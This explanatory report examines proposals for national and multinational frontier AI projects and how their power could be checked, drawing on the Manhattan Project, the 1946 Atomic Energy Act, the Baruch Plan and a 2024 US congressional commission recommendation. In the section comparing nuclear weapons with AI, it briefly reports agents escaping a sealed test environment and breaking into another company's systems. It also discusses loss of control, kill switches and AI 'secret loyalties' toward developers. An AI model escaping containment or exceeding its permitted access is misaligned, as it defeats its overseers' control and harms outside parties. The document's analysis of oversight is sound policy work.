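# National and Multinational Projects to Build Frontier AI: How Their Advocates Would Check the Power

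## What it means to put frontier AI in a single project

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In late 2026 a handful of companies, most of them American, compete to build these models. Some researchers, officials and commentators want a single project to build them instead, under one government or several acting together. Their proposals draw on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States; CERN, the physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states runs near Geneva; and Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly set up a worldwide system of communications satellites. All of these plans would deliberately put a great deal of power in one institution, so it matters a great deal who could restrain it.

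### The models and who makes them

No fixed line separates frontier models from the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", where general-purpose AI can do a variety of tasks instead of one specialised job. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report of November 2026, also defines it by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used for it, because the frontier moves. These definitions work well as descriptions but would work badly as law, because a statute that reserved frontier AI for one project would need a threshold, and somebody would have to keep updating it.

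Developers build a model in stages, starting with a large one called pre-training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. The computing power needed to train a model, and later to run it, is usually called compute. Further training follows, including fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks or makes it more useful in general. The result is a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking its maker, so most companies at the frontier keep their weights private and sell access through an interface (an API) that lets customers send requests and get answers back.

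Few organisations can afford any of this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, gives estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training programme in 2026 and one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size at the frontier, requires three to five billion dollars of capital and roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of grid power.

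At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading public model, with 65 points on the Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles the index from test scores. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between Claude and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. The order was different on Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google held the first three places there in the same week, and OpenAI had nothing in the top ten of the overall list, as IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported. Companies, not government laboratories, held the top places on both lists.

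### Why some people want one project

In the United States, the usual reason for a single project is China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario called the US National Project, in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider the plan unacceptably dangerous. They reconstruct it from the writings of others, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Pooling all American developers' compute might extend the country's lead over China, which Tom's Hardware puts at up to nine months.

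Such plans aim to go beyond today's models and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Definitions of AGI vary. The philosopher William MacAskill, who sets out a plan for a multinational project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), defines it as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He notes that many use the term for much less capable systems. The definition matters because a treaty may tie duties or deadlines to the arrival of AGI. MacAskill's draft treaty would, if necessary, have an expert committee decide whether AGI has arrived.

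Others care more about the race between companies than the race between states. A company that slows down to test its models loses ground to those that do not. A single project would have no domestic rivals to fall behind, and MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is speeding up its own development.

A third hope is that a single project would be harder to steal from. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that one project has fewer security systems that can fail and could draw on the government's own defences. It would also be a more tempting target, and they do not claim to know which effect is larger.

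Advocates of multinational projects also aim to share the benefits. MacAskill wants countries outside the project to gain from it, partly out of fairness and partly so that they have less reason to steal model weights or cut corners on safety. This conflicts with the aim of beating a rival, which favors secrecy and speed, because sharing requires letting other countries in. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically harder to stop when it needed to.

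### What counts as centralised

Hadshar and Davidson's paper *Should there be just one western AGI project* defines centralising development, in a footnote, as merging all the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Either would take substantial involvement by the US government and might amount to nationalisation. In the comments on the forum version, one of the two defined it more briefly as "there's just one project doing pre-training". Development would still count as centralised if other companies fine-tuned that project's models and built and sold products based on them.

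Regulation does not count as centralisation under this definition. If a government made five companies pass safety tests and seek approval before every large training run, development would not be centralised, because each company would still hold its own weights. A commenter objected that such close regulation amounts to centralisation, because one body decides who may train what, when and by which methods. The author replied that the word should refer to what he fears, which is one project with sole control of an extremely powerful technology.

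The author's argument about the weights seems to me the stronger one, because a regulator that can refuse a training run does not gain a model it could use. But the commenter has a point about the power to refuse. An official who could block every company's training runs could also block all but a favourite's, and so gradually create a single project.

A law that capped outsiders' pre-training compute at a fixed amount would also let them build stronger models each year, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. For this reason, Barnett and Scher warn that pre-training compute will probably be an insufficient measure of how dangerous a system is.

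### Three separate choices

Nationalisation, a Manhattan Project and a monopoly involve three choices that a government can make separately, though people often speak of them as the same proposal.

One question is who owns the project. A state can own it outright, companies can own it and work under contract, or several states can hold shares. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist, argues for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he thinks a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay with "oligarchs". His argument would apply equally to one state company or to five. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether a national project should be a single undertaking or include several distinct ones. They also ask how a partnership with private companies might later turn into full nationalisation.

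Proposals also differ on whether anyone else may compete. In MacAskill's, member states would ban frontier training runs outside the project, and the project would try to stay ahead of everyone else by paying for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A multinational project can also add a competitor. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) suggests that countries other than the United States and China pool their pre-training, data and researchers to catch up with the frontier. Part of the case is talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside those two.

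Finally, projects could differ in who may use their models. Hadshar and Davidson sketch a project limited to pre-training and safety testing. It would have to give many private companies access to models close to its best, so that those companies compete to serve the public. At the other extreme, a project could keep its strongest models for the government that runs it.

The plans in the coming sections, and the alternative of having no single project, fall out roughly as follows.

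| Proposal | Who owns or runs it | May others compete? | Who may use the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation | US government pays, companies work under contract | Yes, it asks for no ban | Left open |
| US government project with built-in checks | US government, alone or with companies | Not in pre-training | Varies, from officials to many competing firms |
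| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states jointly | No, nowhere in the world | Members share the benefits |
| CERN for AI | Several states, often European | Yes, in most versions | Usually members' researchers and firms |
| Intelsat for AGI | States and private investors hold shares, companies do the work | Not in member states | Members, with cheap restricted access for countries that stop frontier training |
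| Several developers | Private companies under regulation | Yes | Customers of each company |

### What a monopoly takes away

All the centralised plans would remove the rivals best placed to limit whoever holds the monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would have more resources than any one company had, while fewer outsiders would have both the technical skill to notice malpractice and a motive to expose it. Without competitors, the project would be under no pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. And because a government's attention is limited, a lone project would grow closer to the state than any one of several projects would, leaving the country with fewer independent centres of power.

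Their most worrying case is secret loyalties, their term for hidden biases in an AI system towards the interests of its developers or of a small group. Engineers at other developers might catch such a bias, but if there is only one developer, most of the experts who could find it work for the people who would have put it there.

A single project's charter can include substitutes for competition, such as a duty to sell access or a ban on political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these are as strong as rivals. A company that treats its customers badly loses them to another company, whatever its directors intend, but a charter works only while the people in charge honour it. This seems to me the most important argument against centralisation, and it applies even if those people start with good intentions.

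How much a single project's concentration of power matters depends on the alternative. Four American companies already lead, and if power would gather in one of them anyway, a public project adds less concentration than it first appears to. MacAskill also argues that a coalition is safer than a single state because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on safeguards. He still counts concentration of power among his main hesitations when comparing his plan with well-regulated private companies.

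Barnett and Scher see the same trade-off but are more pessimistic. They rate the danger of misuse by outsiders as low under a US National Project and high under light regulation of companies, because a single project can keep its models from spreading. They rate the dangers of war and of a lasting bad regime as high under the national project and middling under light regulation. They consider the danger of losing control of the AI itself high under both. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher would prefer an international halt.

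### The kinds of check

A check is anything that lets someone outside the project's leadership see, block or undo what it does. Five kinds recur in the proposals: votes, inspection, courts and legislatures, technical locks, and competitors.

How votes are divided matters more than whether there is a board. Under weighted voting, where votes are allotted by investment, one large investor can hold a majority. MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, but would require a larger majority for a few serious ones, such as releasing the model's weights.

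Inspection does not itself stop anything, but the other checks depend on it because a board or judge cannot stop something it does not know about. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes specialised internal auditors and a team, separate from the people managing the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint. Such auditors may report to the leaders they examine, so it matters a great deal who else receives their findings.

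Courts and legislatures are outside the project altogether. The same recommendations would have Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. A legislature can also cut off the project's funding or rewrite its charter. But courts and legislatures are slow, and secrecy can keep the facts from them. Barnett and Scher leave open how a national project could be publicly accountable, "if this is a goal".

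Technical locks can enforce a veto. In MacAskill's plan, the leaders of every founding state could shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch, and each founding state would hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically feasible. Such locks can still work when a party breaks its promises, provided that party does not also control them.

Competing developers check each other's power without being appointed or chartered to do so. They test each other's systems, hire each other's disgruntled staff and take each other's customers. A centralised project by definition gives up this check at home. Any competition left may come from a foreign rival or from companies that fine-tune and sell the project's models, or there may be none.

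## The wartime Manhattan Project and the control of atomic energy after 1945

The Manhattan Project ran in secret with almost no outside checks. After the war, Congress created some checks, and the United States proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic work worldwide under one international authority, but that plan failed. AI proposals draw on both episodes. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation uses the Manhattan Project's name, and the Multinational AGI Consortium, a proposed world monopoly on frontier AI, resembles the international plan.

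### Who ran it

Civilian scientists started the work. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might build a bomb. By 1942 the programme needed factories, and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, handed construction and production to the Army Corps of Engineers. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), he did so because the Corps knew how to build and a military programme was easier to keep secret. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in command. Within two days he had obtained the production site in Tennessee that his predecessor had put off buying.

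Two small groups oversaw Groves. A Military Policy Committee had one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. A Top Policy Group set broad policy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists its members as Bush, his colleague James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. These men could overrule parts of the programme, as in November 1942, when the Military Policy Committee cancelled one of the four methods of making bomb material and sent the other three to full scale without pilot plants. But they all answered to the president and wanted the bomb built, so neither group was an outside check.

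The project also reviewed its own safety. In late 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, had his team build the first experimental reactor under a university grandstand in the middle of the city. He told neither Groves nor the scientific committee that oversaw the work. When they found out, Groves and several scientists, including Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, spent some days satisfying themselves that the chain reaction would not run out of control. The reactor ran safely on 2 December, but the reviewers all had a stake in the project's success and learned of the risk only after construction had begun.

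Private companies did much of the work. Groves persuaded DuPont, the chemical firm, to build and run the plutonium plants, although its managers told him that mass production by 1945 was unlikely. DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs. Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide also had major roles. The companies had some influence over decisions. Three of the four members of the last technical review before full-scale construction came from DuPont. But the companies did not own the bomb material or the bombs, and none had a bomb business that the government had to take over.

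### The money and the secret

According to Gosling, the government invested more than two billion dollars in the Manhattan Project. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson put the workforce at 120,000 in a memorandum (Patterson 1945), and wrote that the money had come from the Corps of Engineers' appropriations and a general fund for "Expediting Production". When the War Department asked for more, he and General Marshall told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project was the reason for the large sums, and described it only in general terms.

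Other members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Congressional leaders buried the funds in larger bills and told colleagues that the items were part of the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Only seven or eight lawmakers knew about one sum of $800 million, according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. When a reporter seemed to have heard of it, Speaker Sam Rayburn told him that a good American would not write about it.

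As a senator, Harry Truman came close to exposing the project. He led an inquiry into war spending and asked about the project's unexplained costs until Stimson persuaded him to stop. He became vice president in January 1945 but still did not learn what the project was. Roosevelt died on 12 April. Stimson mentioned the project to Truman shortly afterwards but gave no full account, and on 24 April he wrote to ask for a meeting on "a highly secret matter" (Stimson 1945, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*). The briefing took place the next day and lasted 45 minutes. Truman had been president, with the authority to order the bomb's use, for 13 days before he heard the project's history and timetable. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima less than four months later.

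The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union, and Joseph Stalin knew about the project before most of the United States Senate did. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other agents since the summer of 1942, according to Gosling, which is why Stalin stayed calm when Truman told him in July 1945 about a powerful new weapon.

Dissent from inside the project had little effect. The Franck Report, written by scientists in Chicago in June 1945, argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon would start an arms race that only international control could stop. Over lunch on 31 May, the government's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, had already rejected a demonstration, and it confirmed its view on 21 June. The physicist Leo Szilard then gathered about 70 signatures on a petition to Truman, but it went through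 Army channels and did not reach him before the bombing. The only successful veto came from a cabinet member, Stimson, who removed Kyoto from the list of targets.

The original reason for haste was the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the programme continued at full speed towards use against Japan. A government project started to beat a rival may not slow down when the rival turns out to be far behind.

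### Britain's right to refuse

On paper, Britain held the strongest outside check on the Manhattan Project during the war. Under the *Quebec Agreement*, which Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed on 19 August 1943, neither country would use the bomb against third parties, or share information about it with them, without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Britain pooled its knowledge and left the large plants to the United States. It also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain should have after the war.

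The consent clause never prevented any action. Britain agreed to the bombing of Japan at a committee meeting in July 1945 without seriously debating whether to refuse. The agreement containing the clause was also secret, so neither legislature could enforce it. The British government did not publish it until 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

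The atomic partnership between the United States and Britain broke down after the war for reasons that matter to any plan with junior partners. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had promised each other full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. In November 1945 Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation". He later told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that the phrase covered only basic science and gave Britain no right to the designs of plutonium plants. American officials also argued that a new agreement might harm the United Nations talks on international control.

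Britain's bargaining power came from its uranium ore. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how Washington reopened negotiations in late 1947 to get that ore. On 7 January 1948 a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right of consent. The United States received most of the available ore, and Britain received information in nine agreed areas.

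### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress had to decide who would run the programme in peacetime. The War Department backed a bill that left room for military officers to lead the programme, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act transferred the whole programme to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's approval.

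The Act created a state monopoly. The government owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it, and private production was a crime. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. A committee of military officers could object to the commission's decisions and take a dispute to the president.

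The Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own staff, could summon witnesses and handled all atomic legislation in both houses, so a few members could block a bill or demand an explanation. These powers were far greater than those of the handful of wartime lawmakers. When the committee's senior Republicans learned in 1947 that a clause gave Britain a say over the use of American bombs, they pressed for its removal, and the State Department consulted the committee before the talks that ended it.

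The Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were both better at getting information about weapons work than at stopping it. In October 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners agreed, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, had lobbied hard for the weapon, so the body that Congress created to oversee the programme was pushing it to go faster. The committee's members knew more about the programme than their colleagues in Congress, and their influence depended on its importance. A legislative committee overseeing AI could develop the same interest in keeping its programme important.

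The commission had a similar conflict, because it had to both promote atomic energy and keep it safe. Congress separated those duties in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee three years later. In its early years the commission also continued the wartime practice of relying on contractors. *Atomic Shield*, its official history by Hewlett and Duncan, recounts how scientists at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, lost faith in the commission's judgement when it turned their laboratory over to Union Carbide.

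The Act's secrecy rules also made cooperation abroad harder by barring any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Arneson called the Act the "inhibiting factor" in sharing information with Britain.

### The Baruch Plan

By September 1945, Stimson had concluded that the United States could not use its bomb to pressure the Soviet Union into becoming freer. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) recommended approaching the Russians directly about limiting the weapon. Truman's government took the matter to the United Nations instead. In March 1946, a group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, produced the plan behind the American proposal.

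Their report started from the technical problem that the same mines, plants and reactors serve both power stations and bombs. Inspectors of nationally owned plants would therefore always be looking for small diversions from lawful work. If an international body ran every dangerous activity instead, any national plant of that kind would itself be a violation, which would make inspection much easier.

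Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose as his delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It would have worked in this order:

1. A treaty would create an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, from raw materials onwards.
2. The authority would license and inspect other atomic work, such as research reactors, and do research of its own so that it stayed ahead of would-be violators.
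3. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages as the system came into operation.
4. Once control was working and penalties were in place, the manufacture of bombs would stop, and the United States would dispose of its existing bombs under the treaty's terms.
5. Offenders would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself or a friend.

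Baruch added the last point. Acheson thought it useless because, whatever the voting rules, a great power could be punished for breaking the treaty only by war or the threat of it.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have made the Americans give up their bombs before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not making its own. Stalin was already running a large secret bomb programme.

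The Soviet Union found the veto harder to give up because most UN members then sided with Washington, and the Americans could probably have steered an authority without one. In July 1946, with the talks under way, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. At the end of December the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet veto applied, and it failed there. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

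It is unclear whether a better offer would have succeeded. Stalin had strong reasons to want his own bomb whatever the Americans proposed, and Baruch's terms gave him an easy way to refuse. The more useful lesson for an AI monopoly is that the leader has to say when it will give up its lead, and the others have to believe it.

### Whether the nuclear comparison fits AI

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026), a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project misleads policymakers about who makes decisions and how tightly anyone can control the technology. She sees a useful but limited parallel between the heads of AI companies and the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in both cases one person makes enormous decisions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet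 can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors. Gibbons wants oversight and regulation that bind every developer.

Her argument supports public control, but the wartime record makes it a weaker case for a secret national project. Congress could not have impeached Roosevelt over a programme that most of its members had never heard of. Moving decisions from a company to a president subjects them to constitutional checks only if somebody outside the executive knows enough to use those checks.

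Gibbons also contrasts nuclear weapons with AI on what the Pentagon calls surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armed forces guard every warhead, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their models widely. Unlike warheads, AI systems can also act to escape containment. She points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She therefore suggests stricter test environments, delays in releasing the most capable models, and firm limits on AI that improves itself.

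AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a trained model is software that companies want to distribute for profit, and because its military value grows by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* summarises in Russian an essay from the journal of that name, which argues that states built nuclear weapons, but private firms are building AI faster than governments can regulate it.

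Frontier AI is already an industry, as atomic energy was not in 1942, and this difference probably matters most for a national project. The government created the atomic industry, paid for it and owned the result, so in 1946 Congress could declare a monopoly without taking a product away from anyone. A government that wanted sole control of frontier AI today would have to buy, command or close companies that already have the staff, the chips, the model weights and millions of customers. It could not easily hide such a takeover from Congress, an advantage the Manhattan Project's critics never had, but it could still hide what the project did with its strongest models.

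Congress loosened the government's atomic monopoly in 1954 because it wanted a nuclear power industry. A new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own and operate reactors under licence. AI already has commercial uses, so an AI monopoly would face pressure to open up from the first day.

LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Events in 1946 partly support them, since the domestic Atomic Energy Act took effect and the international Baruch Plan did not. But the Act's secrecy rules also restricted the sharing of nuclear information, even with Britain, so a country that settles its domestic rules first may bar itself from sharing what it would need to offer its partners.

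## The 2024 recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. On 19 November 2024 its members recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The recommendation is fewer than 150 words long, in a report of nearly 800 pages, and the commissioners did not say in it who would check the programme's power.

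### The Commission and its vote

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, while it was debating closer trade with China. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers wanted it to monitor the executive branch as well as China. Congressional leaders of both parties choose the members. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats, appointed Kuiken, his former national security adviser. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, appointed Leland Miller, whose company sells data on the Chinese economy. The commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a member from each party, and then publish a report.

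The Commission cannot spend money or make rules, so its influence depends on whether lawmakers take up its ideas. They sometimes do. Kuiken, for example, traces the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, to a Commission proposal.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), according to its covering letter. They agreed on ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and listed the AGI programme first. But the vote was on the whole report, which also covers cheap parcels from Chinese online shops, Hong Kong and the Middle East, so it shows only that no commissioner opposed the AGI programme strongly enough to reject the report. Kuiken has said that he proposed the programme to his colleagues.

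### A programme and a priority rating

The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These criteria are inconsistent, because a system that only equalled people at everything would meet the first but not the second, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. The inconsistency matters because a programme that runs until it acquires AGI needs a way to tell when it has finished. The Commission's working paper on Chinese open models, *Two Loops* (2026), still relies on the 2024 definition.

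Congress would give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI "ecosystem".

A DX rating is the highest priority that the US government can give a purchase under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Suppliers must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, which include most military orders, and then ordinary commercial orders. They must pass the rating on when they buy parts for the order, so a rating on an order for AI chips would also apply to orders for their memory and packaging.

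Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who later worked in the White House, described the consequences in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The government would be first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sold, and for chips already running in American data centres. It would also be first in line for AI models, the human-made data that companies buy to train them, and industrial electrical transformers. The rating would not let the government seize private property, but Ball thought it came close to command-and-control powers over any resource that officials judged necessary for the race. He thought the cost was open-ended and could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

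It is less clear that a rating would give the government the models themselves. Under the system's rules, a company may generally turn down a rated order for something it does not supply. Cloud companies sell computing time, so the rating would plainly cover that, but developers that keep their weights private do not sell them. To get the weights, the government would probably need a contract or some stronger legal power.

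The recommendation does not ban other developers, so it would not formally centralise development, but the rating could still push in that direction. When chips and electrical equipment are scarce, filling the government's orders first can leave other customers with too little to train a competitive model. As long as the government kept ordering, companies with its contracts would gain at the expense of those without.

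### What the commissioners left open

The commissioners named no agency, director or board to run the programme. They did not say who would own the models or hold the weights, whether the public could use the models, or who could stop a dangerous training run. They did not ask for inspectors or reports to Congress. They also set no rule for what should happen if China turned out to be far behind, as Germany did in 1944 in the race to build an atomic bomb.

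For the AGI programme, the commissioners asked only for money, contracts and priority, though other recommendations in the same report show that they knew how to assign a duty to an office and require a report. They wanted the Commerce Department to inform congressional committees within 30 days whenever it licensed an export to a company on its trade blacklist, and they wanted a task force on China's access to technology, overseen by the national security adviser, with its own budget and staff. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's technology chapter, proposed that the Department of Health and Human Services approve and oversee Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, and that the White House science office draw up a plan for quantum supply chains.

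The chapter's findings and recommendations contain no safeguard for the programme either. Ball reported that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere in the report except in the recommendation, although the chapter has a detailed section on AI. He suspected that some authors had inserted the idea late to see how the public would react. He thought the phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds" was unlike the rest of the prose. The Commission's published files read "surpass", so the phrase is weak evidence of a late insertion, and the absence of any supporting discussion is better evidence.

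Ball listed questions that the commissioners had not addressed. Who would lead the programme? Would the government merge the top AI companies, and if so, who would choose between their different technical approaches? Could the many foreign citizens on the companies' staff take part? Would the military release AGI to the public or keep it for the government and its partners? He also pointed out that federal officials were investigating or trying to break up some of the companies the programme would depend on.

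The commissioners write recommendations and Congress writes laws, so a short recommendation can reasonably leave staffing and mergers to others. They have left large gaps in other proposals too. When they later proposed a new agency for export controls and sanctions, they did not say which department should house it. Kuiken explained on ChinaTalk that the subject is controversial in Congress, where several committees have a claim to it. Leaving the design of oversight to the executive branch is harder to defend, because any oversight would have to restrain that branch.

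Ball also doubted that AGI would need enormous data centres, and he expected the next generation of models to disappoint. This part of his criticism has held up poorly, since models have kept improving quickly and their makers have kept building larger clusters. His questions about who decides still apply, and a bigger programme would make them more pressing.

### Kuiken's answer

In February 2025 Axios asked Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, what the programme would involve. Kuiken said it would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He compared it to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, which he described as contracts with industry.

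The comparison doesn't settle who would control the models, because AI companies already own theirs, whereas the wartime contractors never owned the bombs. A contract could leave the weights with the company, as when a ministry buys ordinary software, transfer them to the Pentagon, or give each side a copy. These arrangements would distribute power very differently, yet all of them fit Kuiken's description.

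When the interviewer asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the United States government had the capability, and that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He accepted that there were risks along the way and said the country would have to confront them. Asked about regulation, Schriver said the administration was not "completely allergic" to it, and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

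Kuiken's preference is reasonable, and many people who oppose his programme share it. But it is not a check on power, because it compares two possible owners of AGI without describing what either could be stopped from doing. It also doesn't address the danger of a system escaping its makers' control, which exists whichever government paid for the system. American democracy is preferable because voters, courts and legislators can restrain the government, and the secrecy of Kuiken's wartime model largely prevented them from doing so.

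Contracts bring some checks. Congress must provide the money, auditors can examine how the government spends it, and a company can refuse terms it finds unacceptable. The recommendation would weaken Congress's control over funding by letting officials commit the government for several years at a time. Congress can cut funds that it approves every year, but if lawmakers changed their minds about a multiyear contract, stopping it would be slower and more expensive, probably with penalties for breaking it. Data centre builders have good reason to want long commitments, since they cannot plan around an annual vote.

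Companies would also be less free to refuse because the government could go ahead of them in the queue for chips. The recommendation's contracts would pay companies that join, and its priority rating would threaten the supplies of those that stay out. None of this requires bad intentions, but the commissioners proposed nothing to limit it.

### Whether China was racing

*US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters report by Anna Tong from the day the recommendation was published, quoted the commissioner Jacob Helberg as saying that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. His example of how government and industry could work together was faster permits for data centres, a far smaller step than a Manhattan Project.

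Critics replied that the report gave no evidence for Helberg's claim, and the technology chapter's findings support them. The commissioners found that the United States led the world in AI models and total computing power, and that it and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips. China was advancing rapidly but with "mixed success". It was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models, and it wanted AI for economic growth and for military uses such as autonomous vehicles and data processing. These aims do not imply that China was trying to build a system that surpasses people at everything.

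China's best-known statement of its aims is a plan that its State Council published in July 2017. It set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, and it called for more comprehensive laws and ethical norms. The plan reads like industrial policy, so it does not support Helberg. It does not refute him either, because it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders have wanted since. It came years before ChatGPT changed most people's expectations of the technology, and governments do not publish their most sensitive plans.

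The critics also found technical mistakes. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the text, but the report could still be right about the importance of AGI.

Kuiken replied to this criticism that the United States should not wait for evidence. He told Axios that Americans should assume that China might surprise them at any time, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This was soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that its models were closer to the leading American ones than many people had thought. Kuiken had a point, because a government that waits for certainty about a secret programme will act late.

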